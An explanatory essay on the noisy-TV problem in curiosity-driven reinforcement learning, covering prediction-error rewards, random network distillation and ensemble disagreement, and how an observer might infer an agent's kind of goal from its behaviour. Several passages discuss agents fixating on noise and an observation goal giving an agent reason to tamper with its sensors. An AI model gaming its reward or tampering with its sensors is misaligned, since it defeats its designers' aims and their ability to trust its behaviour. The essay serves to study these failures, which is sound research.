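# The noisy-TV problem as a test for goals about an agent's own uncertainty

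## The noisy TV and the three things a goal can be about

The noisy-TV problem is a thought experiment about artificial agents that explore by seeking out what they cannot predict. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) describe an agent that must find a valuable item in a maze. The maze also contains a television, and the agent holds the remote control. The television has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press of the button switches to a random channel. The agent gets no feedback from the maze until it reaches the item, so the agent's designers add a small reward for every wrong prediction of what comes next. In a new corridor, the agent gets this reward until it has learned what the corridor looks like. With the remote control, it keeps getting the reward, because even after seeing every show it cannot predict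 which one will come next. The agent therefore stops exploring and stays in front of the television.

A noisy TV, in the wider sense, is any source of observations that stays unpredictable however long an agent watches it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on when the agent arrives from one that the agent switches on. An agent with a remote control decides when a new image appears but never what it shows, and *CIG* (2026) identifies this combination as the one that traps agents driven by prediction error. The resulting behaviour is called fixation, which means staying at a noise source, or returning to it, at a rate that does not fall with experience.

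The problem is old. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that early computational accounts of curiosity rewarded surprising observations, while later ones rewarded improvement in prediction instead. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a noisy TV into a simulated maze and found that learning slowed drastically. Hou and colleagues still consider robust exploration around noise an open problem.

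Engineers mostly treat an agent's fixation on a useless screen as a defect to remove. But the fixation is also evidence about the agent's goal, and an observer could set up such a screen on purpose to find out what that goal is.

### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen.

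A reward is a number that scores each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as about 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Rewards that come with the task, such as a point for reaching the end of a maze, are extrinsic. They are often rare, which leaves the agent little to learn from. Intrinsic rewards are computed by the agent itself, which can do so at every step. Hou and colleagues write the total reward as the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. For the agent at the television, the intrinsic reward is its prediction error, the distance between what its model predicted and what it then observed.

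### Hidden states and beliefs

Most agents cannot see everything that matters. In Murphy's example, an agent receives an image of a door that could come from many different places in a building, each requiring a different action. The standard model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a hidden state s, which is the actual state of the world, and an observation o, which is what the agent's sensors receive. The observation depends on s, often with errors.

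For a householder in bed at night, the state is whether the house is safe. The observation is the colour of an alarm panel on the bedroom wall, green or red, and the panel is sometimes wrong. The householder therefore has to work with a belief b, a set of probabilities for what direct observation does not settle.

The householder updates a belief in two steps. The first is to allow for how the state may have changed since the last look, including through the householder's own actions. The second is to raise or lower the probability of each possible state according to how well it explains what the panel shows, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the householder starts out 90% confident that the house is safe, and the panel shows green 95% of the time when the house is safe and 20% of the time when it is not. A green light then raises the householder's confidence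 to about 98%, and a red light lowers it to 36%.

A belief can also cover the rules of the world, such as how often the panel errs. The same arithmetic applies, because an unknown rule is a hidden quantity that doesn't change.

### Three kinds of goal

The letters s, o and b give three different things for a goal to be about.

The householder may want the house to be safe. This is a world-state goal, written r(s), because whether it is met depends on the state of the world, whatever the agent sees or believes. If the doors are locked and nobody has broken in, the goal is met, even if the householder lies awake convinced that the house is unsafe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes in formal terms that an agent can achieve a goal about hidden states without knowing it.

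The householder may instead want the panel to show green. This is an observation goal, r(o), because whether it is met depends on what the sensors show. Locking the back door helps achieve it, and so does putting green film over the lamp. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes a similar case, in which an agent's observations of a diamond's position can become corrupted and a reward based on them can be wrong.

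These two goals are less distinct than the notation suggests. The panel is part of the house, so "the panel is green" is also a fact about the world, and *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) calls it trivial to recast a reward on observations as a reward on states. When the sensor's reading doesn't match the thing it measures, what matters for an observer is which of the two the goal depends on.

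Finally, the householder may want to be sure whether the house is safe. This is a belief-directed goal, written ρ(b) (rho of b), and its satisfaction depends on the agent's own beliefs or uncertainty. Finding a smashed window settles the question just as well as finding every window shut, so a 2% belief that the house is safe satisfies this householder as fully as a 98% belief, and a 50% belief is the worst of all. Being sure also doesn't require seeing the thing in question. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues point out in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that a searcher can know where a hidden object is without ever having seen it, by visiting every location but one.

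A householder who wants safety cannot see s either, and has to act on the probability that the house is safe, which is also computed from b. But expected safety rises in proportion to that probability, whereas a reward for certainty has to be high when the probability is near 0 or 1 and low in between. A reward that is linear in the belief is an ordinary reward on states, and Molloy (2026) draws the boundary there in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*.

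Belief-directed goals can also aim for more uncertainty. Molloy's applications include sensing, where the designer wants less uncertainty, and covert or privacy-preserving control, where the designer wants more. The agent at the television has a belief-directed goal too, because its reward depends on its own predictions. It is rewarded for an image only if it did not expect that image, so unlike the householder, who wants to be sure, it gains from being wrong.

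Real systems may well mix these goals. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) adds a reward that depends on states and actions to one that depends on beliefs and actions, so an agent built that way has goals about both the world and its own beliefs.

### What more data can and cannot remove

There are two kinds of uncertainty, and the difference matters for an agent watching a noisy TV. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it.

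A bent coin has both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten tosses with seven heads, its belief about the chance of heads centres on 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After a thousand tosses with 700 heads, it centres on 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The epistemic uncertainty about the chance of heads is nearly gone. But the next toss is still uncertain. An agent that always bets on heads will lose about three times in ten, even after a million tosses.

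A television that shows random channels is like a coin with more sides. If ten channels are equally likely, the agent can soon become confident of this, but it will still guess wrong nine times out of ten. Its prediction error never goes away, even though its model has nothing left to learn about the television. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test world of 30 by 30 cells in which a model can learn to predict what one half of the grid will show but can never learn to predict the other half.

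Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is a fact about the current state, and a single look removes all doubt about it. The next toss creates new doubt. A source of noise can therefore keep producing uncertainty that an agent can resolve by looking, even when the agent has no rules left to learn from it. So what an agent does around a source of noise will depend on whether its goal is about the fixed rules or the current state.

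### Reading a goal from behaviour

An observer who sees only a trained system's behavior may want to know which kind of goal it has. The answer matters because the goals favor different actions in unusual situations. For example, an observation goal gives an agent a reason to tamper with its sensors, and an agent that aims only to be certain has no reason to avoid bad news.

In ordinary situations the three goals lead to much the same behavior. Three householders, each with a different one of these goals, might all get up on the same night, lock the back door and look at the panel, and the night's events wouldn't show which goal each one has. The one who wants safety looks because an open door would need closing, and the one who wants green looks because the panel is where green appears. The one who wants to be sure looks in order to find out, and locks the door because there is less uncertainty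 about a door that has just been locked.

An agent whose goal concerns only the state of the world still has to gather information to find out what that state is. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) describes this as addressing uncertainty only indirectly, but from outside, such an agent can look just like one whose goal is to reduce its uncertainty. For example, as Araya-López and colleagues observe, a designer can model medical diagnosis with an ordinary reward for a correct final guess, and a diagnoser with that reward will order tests until the answer is fairly clear, much as one that valued certainty for its own sake would. The researchers grant that one can argue that acquiring information is always a means and never an end, but they reply that designers do sometimes separate the two, for instance in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what the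 watcher will find or how to react to it.

The strength of an agent's interest in information can be just as hard to infer from its behaviour. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* analyses a small problem with two hidden states and a horizon of one step, in which an agent can either commit to a choice or observe first. If the agent's weight on information is above a certain threshold, it observes before committing and gets the same expected reward however large the weight is. Its behaviour in this problem therefore doesn't show how far the weight exceeds the threshold.

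Even unlimited observation may not reveal which reward is behind a policy. Murphy describes a footballing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. An observer would notice that bonus because it changes the best behaviour. But suppose each state has an arbitrary score, and the agent's bonus at each step is the discounted score of the state it enters minus the score of the state it leaves. The intermediate scores cancel along any path, so the total reward changes only by a constant and the best policy stays the same. Infinitely many rewards therefore fit the same optimal behaviour. An observer has to aim for something less specific than the exact reward, such as the kind of goal, and look for situations where different kinds of goal lead to different behaviour.

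Green film over the panel is one such situation, because it lets the observer distinguish wanting safety from wanting a green light. A noisy TV supplies useless information, which the observer needs to distinguish wanting information from wanting what information is useful for.

A noisy TV in the spare room has no effect on the locks or the panel, so a householder who wants safety has no reason to watch it, and neither does one who wants a green light. An agent rewarded for prediction error always has a reason to keep watching, because it can never learn to predict the images. A householder who wants to be sure whether the house is safe has no reason to watch, because the images carry no information about that. An agent that wants to learn how televisions work would watch for a while and then leave, as it would leave the coin once it knew the bias. The last three goals are all belief-directed,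 but only the reward for prediction error would make an agent fixate on the TV.

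## Why an agent rewarded for prediction error stays at a source of noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error learns a world model and a policy at the same time. The model predicts the next observation from the latest one and the agent's action, and the policy chooses the action. At every step, the agent's reward is the model's prediction error, measured against the real observation. Training then improves the model's prediction of that observation and changes the policy so that the agent more often takes actions that lead to large errors.

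The policy sends the agent to places where the model predicts badly, but each visit gives the model data to learn from. As the errors there shrink, so does the reward, and the policy starts to send the agent elsewhere. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the agent at this point as getting "bored". If the model could learn its world completely, the agent would move from one unfamiliar place to the next until no errors remained.

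Schmidhuber proposed this reward in a 1990 thesis and in another 1991 paper, on curiosity and boredom. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) restates the idea and points out its flaw, which is that in a partly random environment the agent will concentrate on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable". *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) traces the flaw to the first versions' optimistic assumption that a model with a large error is about to improve. The example of a screen, absent from *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, appears in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which imagines an agent "sitting in front of a screen full of white noise".

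### Two ways to score an error

The reward comes in two main forms, and Burda and colleagues give both in their large-scale study. The first is surprise:

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and p is the probability that the model gave to what came next. The symbol φ stands for a function that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The second form is the squared distance between the model's prediction f and the features that the agent then observes:

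r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The two forms agree if the model's predicted distribution for the features is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its prediction, because the logarithm of a bell curve is minus the squared distance from its centre, apart from a scale and a constant.

Burda and colleagues found that predicting raw pixels instead of features worked badly in every environment they tried, probably because small, irrelevant details dominate the error. They mostly used two kinds of features. Random features come from a neural network whose random starting weights never change. Inverse dynamics features come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took from the images before and after a step. This training favors keeping information about what the agent's actions affect and dropping the rest, so in principle the features should leave out a screen that flickers by itself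 on the far side of a room.

### The floor under the reward

Suppose an agent can watch a television with four equally likely channels or look around a bend in a nearby corridor. On the agent's first visit to the corridor, its model assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four possible views around the bend, so the surprise at the true view is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The first image on the television also has a surprise of 2 bits, so the agent has no reason yet to prefer either.

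If the model learns by counting, then after n visits to the bend, all with the same view, it gives that view a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The surprise is 1.3 bits on the second visit, 0.35 bits on the eleventh and 0.004 bits on the thousandth, for a total of about 27 bits over the thousand visits. At the television, the counts for the four channels stay roughly level and each probability stays near 1/4, so a thousand images add up to a little over 2,000 bits. Even with a perfect model of both, the agent would get 2 bits at every step in front of the television and 0 bits at every step in the corridor.

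In general, if the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, the average surprise is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of p, the average surprise that remains when the model has every probability right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they match. Training can reduce only the second term. Burda and colleagues conclude that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will look for the transitions with the highest entropy.

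Both terms are present when a television shows one channel 70% of the time and each of three others 10% of the time. A model that starts by treating all four as equally likely has an average surprise of 2 bits. Once it has learned the true frequencies, the average is 1.36 bits and stays there. The reward falls by about a third because the model has learned all it can, so the fall does not mean that the agent will lose interest altogether.

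The lowest expected squared error a model can reach is the variance of the possible observations, added up over all the features or pixels. It reaches this minimum by predicting the average of those observations, and any other prediction adds its own squared distance from the average. A model trained to minimize squared error on random black and white dots learns to predict grey everywhere, and it is wrong about every dot by the same amount each time.

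Sources of noise rank differently under the two floors. The table below shows both floors for a screen of 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1).

| What the screen shows | Average surprise with a perfect model | Average squared error with the best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed image | 0 bits | 0 |
| All black or all white, equally likely | 1 bit | 50 |
| One of four quarters lit, equally likely | 2 bits | 37.5 |
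| Every pixel black or white at random | 200 bits | 50 |

An agent rewarded for surprise, with a model that can represent these probabilities, would prefer the four quarters to the screen that flips between black and white. An agent rewarded for squared error in pixels would prefer the flipping screen, which would give it the same reward as 200 independent random dots. If the squared error is instead measured in features that are the same for every image on the screen, the error is zero and the agent has no reason to watch.

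The floor also explains why an agent might explore for a long time before it settles at the television. An agent that leaves the four-channel television for a 20-step trip gives up 40 bits of surprise. Ignoring discounting, an agent that can estimate these amounts should go only when it expects more than 40 bits from the trip. An unexplored maze may well offer that much at first. As the model learns the maze, fewer trips yield more surprise than staying would, because the television remains as surprising as before.

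### Experiments with a source of noise

Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in the games they tried, so they built a maze of nine rooms in the Unity game engine to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a task reward of 1. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, whereas agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

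The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning for agents with either kind of feature, though in long enough runs they sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

This 2018 experiment is the classic demonstration of the problem, but it measured task reward, not time spent at the television. We would expect agents that stood in front of the screen to learn slowly, as these did, but the published curves don't show where they stood. Their eventual success doesn't show that the television had stopped rewarding them, because they also had a goal in the world, and the reward for reaching it may have come to outweigh the reward for prediction error.

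*Curiosity-Critic* measured how much time agents spent at a source of noise in a grid world with one learnable half and one unlearnable half. Each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. In the learnable half, a cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half it shows a new random pattern at every visit. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error spent 11.2% of its early steps in the learnable half. That share was essentially zero by step 15,000 and stayed there until the run ended at step 35,000. An agent that moved at random spent 42.6% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half.

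This behavior counts as fixation, but every agent started in the noisy half, right at the boundary. The result is therefore stronger evidence that such an agent stays with noise than that it would cross a maze to find it.

At the end of the run, the curious agent's model was about equally wrong in both halves. In the noisy half, the best possible prediction is grey, which leaves an error of √50, or about 7.07 (the error is the distance itself, not its square). In the learnable half, the error could have gone to zero, but the model still averaged 7.11, while the random agent's model had reached 2.35. The curious agent spent its time in the noisy half, where it could not reduce the error.

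Inverse dynamics features do not protect an agent from noise that its own action triggers. Hou and colleagues tested them in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited during training. An agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse dynamics features covered 90.9% of the bins. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8%. The features probably keep the noise because the network is trained to identify which action the agent took, and random readings are the clearest sign of the noisy action.

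Coverage is still an indirect measure of fixation, but it is more direct here than task reward was in the maze, because the car cannot reach a new bin while the noise is on. All seven methods in the comparison lost some coverage, and the least affected lost 12% of its coverage.

### A doorway in Montezuma's Revenge

One of the clearest cases of fixation occurred in an experiment with no added TV. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested an exploration bonus based on errors in predicting a fixed function of the current observation. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical agent whose bonus was based on errors in predicting the next observation. One of the test games was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms in which points are rare and hard to reach.

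Once training had settled, the researchers found the comparison agent going back and forth between two rooms. The cause was a feature of their set-up called sticky actions. At each step, there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use sticky actions to stop agents from memorising a winning sequence of moves, but the randomness also meant that an agent near the edge of a room could not know whether its next step would take it across.

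Sticky actions make every step in the game a little unpredictable, but the agent chose the doorway. Burda and colleagues point to the uncertainty about crossing, and the arithmetic of squared error may explain why that uncertainty produced so much reward. In the middle of a room, an extra step moves a small figure by a few pixels, while at the boundary it can replace the entire screen. If one of two images appears with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, the best prediction leaves an average squared error of 3/16 of the squared distance between them. The entropy is about 0.8 bits in either place, but the distance between images of two different rooms is much larger than the distance between images that differ only in the figure's position.

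The agent's final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no exploration bonus. The researchers saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

The doorway is a useful case for inferring a goal from behaviour because pacing between two rooms looks nothing like watching television. An observer might think the agent is lost, patrolling or trying to get past an obstacle. The explanation becomes clear only when the observer asks what the agent's model can't predict there. The evidence is limited because the researchers describe the pacing but don't report how much time the agent spent on it.

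### Orderly processes that act as noise

Randomness is only one reason why a prediction can go on failing. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error in the random-network-distillation paper:

1. **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
2. **Randomness.** The thing to predict is itself random. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
3. **A misspecified model.** The model lacks information it would need, or belongs to a class too limited to fit the pattern.
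4. **Learning dynamics.** A good enough model exists within the class, but training fails to find it.

Only the first makes prediction error useful for exploration, but the agent gets the same reward for an error of a given size whatever its source.

The third source can turn a deterministic process into a noisy TV. For example, a television might repeat the channels 1, 2, 1, 3 forever. A model given the last two channels can predict the next one without error. A model given only the current channel can predict that 1 follows 2 and 3, but not whether 2 or 3 follows 1. Its surprise alternates between 0 bits and 1 bit, an average of half a bit per step, and more observation won't lower that average. Here the missing information is in the past, but it could also be behind a wall or inside a machine.

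A model may also have all the information it needs to predict something but be too simple to use it. The random channels in a simulated maze usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose starting value determines its output, so anyone who knew the program and the starting value could predict every channel. The agent's model is too simple to do this, so the agent will treat the sequence as random.

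With the fourth source, a better training method would reduce the error, but more training data may not. A network might have enough capacity to learn the 1, 2, 1, 3 sequence and still settle on a poor solution. Schmidhuber similarly wrote in 2006 that, under the original reward, high error need not lead to improvement even in a deterministic world, because the predictor and its learning algorithm are limited.

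Whether something acts as a noisy TV depends partly on the agent's model. An agent with a weak model may fixate on a pattern that an agent with a stronger model would learn in minutes and leave. An observer could easily mistake this for a difference between their goals.

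## Random network distillation: predicting a fixed function instead of the future

An agent rewarded for prediction error fixates on noise because no model can forecast a random image. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, still rewards the agent for a network's errors, but that network is trained to reproduce a second network's output for an image the agent has already received, rather than to forecast future images.

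The second network, called the target, starts with random weights and keeps them for the whole of training. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x), which have no particular meaning. The first network, called the predictor, receives the same observation and produces its own list, f̂(x). Training adjusts the predictor on the observations the agent has collected so far, to bring its output closer to the target's. At each step, the agent's intrinsic reward is the copying error that remains on the new observation x′:

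r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The predictor usually copies the fixed network's output more accurately on images that resemble its training images. Its error should therefore be large on an unfamiliar image and shrink as the agent meets more images like it. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varied the proportions, and measured the error on new examples of the other digit. The error was lower when the training set contained more examples of that digit.

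### Why a random transition adds no error

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next image is A or B, and the target network outputs 3 for A and 7 for B. A model that has to predict the output before the toss does best by predicting 5, which gives a squared error of 4 every time. RND's predictor receives the image after the toss, so it can learn to output 3 for A and 7 for B, and its error then falls to zero even though the toss is still random. For the same reason, an RND agent should soon stop getting an exploration reward at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge that trapped an agent rewarded for forecasting errors, because both rooms become familiar.

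Burda and colleagues argue that RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error, randomness and misspecification. It removes randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. It removes misspecification because both networks receive the same image and the predictor can have the target's architecture, so a predictor with the target's weights would copy it perfectly. Error from too little data remains, as the designers intend, and so does error from poor training.

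### What the copying error measures

Burda and colleagues also connect the copying error to a standard way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs like those in the data and to disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs indicates how much uncertainty the data leave about the function being learned.

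The argument starts with an ensemble learning a function whose correct value is zero everywhere. Each member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one. To make the sum zero on the data, the trainable function has to copy the random one with the sign reversed. A member's error on a new input is whatever it fails to cancel. If the members are right on average, the mean of their squared errors is the ensemble's variance. In RND, each number in the target's output corresponds to one member.

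This was an argument by analogy until Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved a version of it for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. In that limit, half the average squared copying error over K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The error is halved because it contains equal amounts of randomness from the target's weights and the predictor's starting weights. In an experiment with ten training points, the gap between the two quantities shrank as the networks became wider. It is not yet known how the two are related at realistic widths, where networks also learn their own features.

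The variance depends on which inputs the networks have trained on, but not on the outputs they learned for those inputs. RND therefore measures how poorly the agent's past images determine some arbitrary function of the present image. An agent could know everything about a television's rules, for instance that every dot is black or white with equal probability, and still get a reward for the next pattern of dots.

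### Scores and dangerous objects

In a landmark result in 2018, the RND agent reached an average score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The benefit varied between games. On Private Eye, the agent scored 8,666 with RND and 105 without it, while on Solaris RND made little difference. Later methods have scored higher. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Montezuma's Revenge of 5,494 for a new run of RND and 8,238 for its own variant.

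Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in the game's first level, and one run found 21 of the 24. They scored best when they handled objects such as keys, but their scores did not stay high. The researchers attributed this to the agents having no reason to repeat an interaction once it had become routine, which is the behavior a reward for unfamiliarity should produce.

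When trained with both rewards, the agent often kept playing with things that could kill it after it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such scenes are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. The positions of the skull and the agent also combine to produce many slightly different images, which may have slowed the predictor's learning.

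Nothing in the agent's reward refers to danger, although an observer might conclude that the agent likes it. The researchers noticed the behavior by watching the agent, and they do not report how often it occurred or whether it faded with more training.

### Four channels and an endless supply

RND removes the reward for not knowing which image will come next. It still rewards the agent for images it has not seen before, and some televisions can supply such images indefinitely.

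Suppose a simplified agent gets a reward of 1 for an image it has never seen and 0 for any other, and a television picks each image uniformly at random from N images. After n images, the probability that the next one is new is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, and the total reward cannot exceed N. The table compares this probability with the surprise that the same television would give an agent with a perfect forecasting model.

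| Images in the set | Next is new after 10 images | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Surprise per image, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 2 bits |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | about 0% | about 0% | 6.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 13.3 bits |
| 2²⁰⁰ (200 random dots) | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | 200 bits |

With four channels, the simplified agent has nearly always seen them all within twenty images and then runs out of reward, while an agent rewarded for surprise never does. If the screen instead shows 200 random dots, neither agent runs out of reward.

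Unlike this simplified agent, a real predictor needs many training steps to learn an image, so even four channels will give reward for longer than the table implies. It also generalises, so a new image can give very little reward. In the extreme case where each number in the target's output is a weighted sum of the 200 pixels plus a constant, each number has only 201 unknowns. A predictor of the same form that had fitted 201 sufficiently varied images exactly would be correct for all 2²⁰⁰ images, so the endless television would stop giving reward after a few hundred of them.

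Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a predictor might copy the target too well, and replied that this had not happened with standard training in their experiment with digits. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show that it can happen. They trained a predictor on points around a circle and measured its error across the whole plane. The error was about as low in the middle of the circle, where there were no training points, as on the circle itself. They conclude that the problem depends on both networks, because the error stays high on unfamiliar inputs only if the target varies in ways that the predictor can't easily infer from its training data.

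Their remedy is a target made of random waves, with a setting that controls how sharply the output changes from one input to another. In their tests, this improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. It would probably also prolong the reward an agent gets from a television showing endless static, since every new pattern of dots is an unfamiliar input.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) found that RND detects large changes in an image but that small ones are almost invisible to it. A noisy television in the corner of a large scene may therefore attract an RND agent only weakly. Pecháč and colleagues think the agents mistook noise for novelty in the game Pitfall!, where creatures blink and move at random in rooms that look much alike. Every method they tried scored zero there, which fits this explanation, but the scores could also be zero because points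 in the game are too rare to find.

### The same method with two inputs

The grid world in *Curiosity-Critic*, which has fixed patterns in one half and random ones in the other, directly tests how an endless supply of images affects RND. One version of RND received the agent's location, coded as 60 numbers marking the row and column, and another received the cell's 200 pixels. Every agent also trained a separate world model to predict the pixels from the location, and the last column of the table gives that model's error in the learnable half. The figures are averages over five runs of 35,000 steps.

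| Agent | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final error of the world model there |
|---|---|---|
| RND given the location | 52.8% | 2.220 |
| RND given the pixels | 1.3% | 6.842 |
| Rewarded for raw prediction error | about 0% | 7.114 |
| Moving at random | 42.6% | 2.348 |

With pixels as input, RND did almost as badly as raw prediction error. The share of time the agent spent in the learnable half fell from 22.3% early in training to 1.3% at the end. The version with location as input also started in the noisy half but spread out over the grid, so the starting position alone doesn't explain this result.

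The grid's design makes this close to a comparison between a small set of images and an endless one. The patterns in the learnable half are all cyclic shifts of a single row of 200 pixels, so the agent could see at most 200 different images there, compared with 2²⁰⁰ in the other half. The grid has no television that picks at random from a few images, so the prediction that an RND agent's reward for watching one would fade is based on the formula, in which the reward depends on the image and the agent's past training but not on the order of the images.

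The version that received the location escaped the trap because the random pixels did not affect its reward. A cell has the same row and column at every visit, so it becomes familiar whatever its screen shows. But this agent did not learn to avoid noise. It spent 47.2% of its late steps in the noisy half, where its world model had nothing to learn, about what one would expect from an agent that treats all cells alike.

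These results contradict OpenAI's announcement of RND, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, which describes the method as "immune to the noisy-TV problem" and gives a television playing static as an example of that problem. The argument for immunity covers uncertainty about which image will come next, but not static, where each image is new.

### The size of the set as a test

An observer can use this weakness to tell whether an agent is rewarded for unfamiliar images or for failed forecasts. A television that switches at random among four channels should separate the two. An agent rewarded for failed forecasts has a reason to stay because it can't predict the next channel, while an RND agent that receives the pixels should lose interest as the channels become familiar. Adding more channels should make the RND agent stay longer. Static wouldn't separate them, because either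 reward can hold an agent there, and the RND agent's interest should last unless its predictor generalises too well.

The larger the set of images, the longer the observer has to watch. In the simplified calculation, an agent that has seen 1,000 images from a set of 10,000 still finds nine out of ten new, so its continued interest at that point is weak evidence about whether it will ever leave. Camera grain makes every frame of a four-channel television slightly different, but changes that small should hardly affect RND.

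Whether the agent keeps watching the TV also depends on what else it can explore. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary, so when the errors shrink everywhere, the reward does not shrink in proportion. An agent might therefore stay with four familiar channels because everything else is even more familiar. Something new elsewhere, such as an unopened room, would give it a reason to leave.

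If the agent leaves static, its reward may still be RND, because a version of RND that receives only the agent's location would make it leave too. Individual preferences are also weak evidence. Fang and colleagues compared five states that an RND predictor had trained on equally often and found that their rewards differed considerably. An agent may therefore prefer one of two equally varied televisions only because of the random weights in its target network. An observer who can train several agents could give each a different target network and check whether the preference persists.

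## Ensemble disagreement and other rewards for what can still be learned

Random network distillation can hold an agent at static because every frame is new, even though the agent's model has nothing left to learn there. Several other methods try to reward only the part of a prediction error that more data would remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, explain the difficulty with a standard result from statistics, which splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

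total error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes around their true average. Bias and variance describe what would happen if the same model were trained many times, each time on a different sample of data. Bias is the squared gap between the models' average prediction and the true average, and variance is the spread of their predictions around their own average. More data can't reduce the noise, or the bias of a model that is too simple for its task. It does reduce the variance, so a curious agent should look for variance, but the agent observes only the sum of the three.

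### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, estimate the variance directly by training several models at once. They use five, each of which predicts the features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random resample of the agent's data. The agent's reward is the variance of their predictions:

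r = (1/K) Σ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here K is the number of models, fₖ(x, a) is the prediction of model k, and f̄(x, a) is the average prediction. The formula doesn't include the next observation, so the agent gets its reward for choosing an action whose result the models disagree about, whatever that result turns out to be.

Suppose three models predict the brightness of a screen that shows black (0) or white (100) at random, and of a wall around a corner, whose brightness is always 80. The numbers below are invented.

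| What the models predict | Model A | Model B | Model C | Disagreement (the reward) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, before training | 20 | 50 | 95 | 950 | 3,475 |
| Screen, after 100 frames | 47 | 50 | 56 | 14 | 2,515 |
| Screen, after 10,000 frames | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 0.14 | 2,500 |
| Wall, before training | 20 | 50 | 95 | 950 | 1,575 |
| Wall, after training | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

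None of the models can predict the next frame on the screen, so each learns to predict the average, 50. Their predictions are wrong on every frame, but they match, so the disagreement disappears. An agent rewarded for the error in the last column would still get 2,500 per frame.

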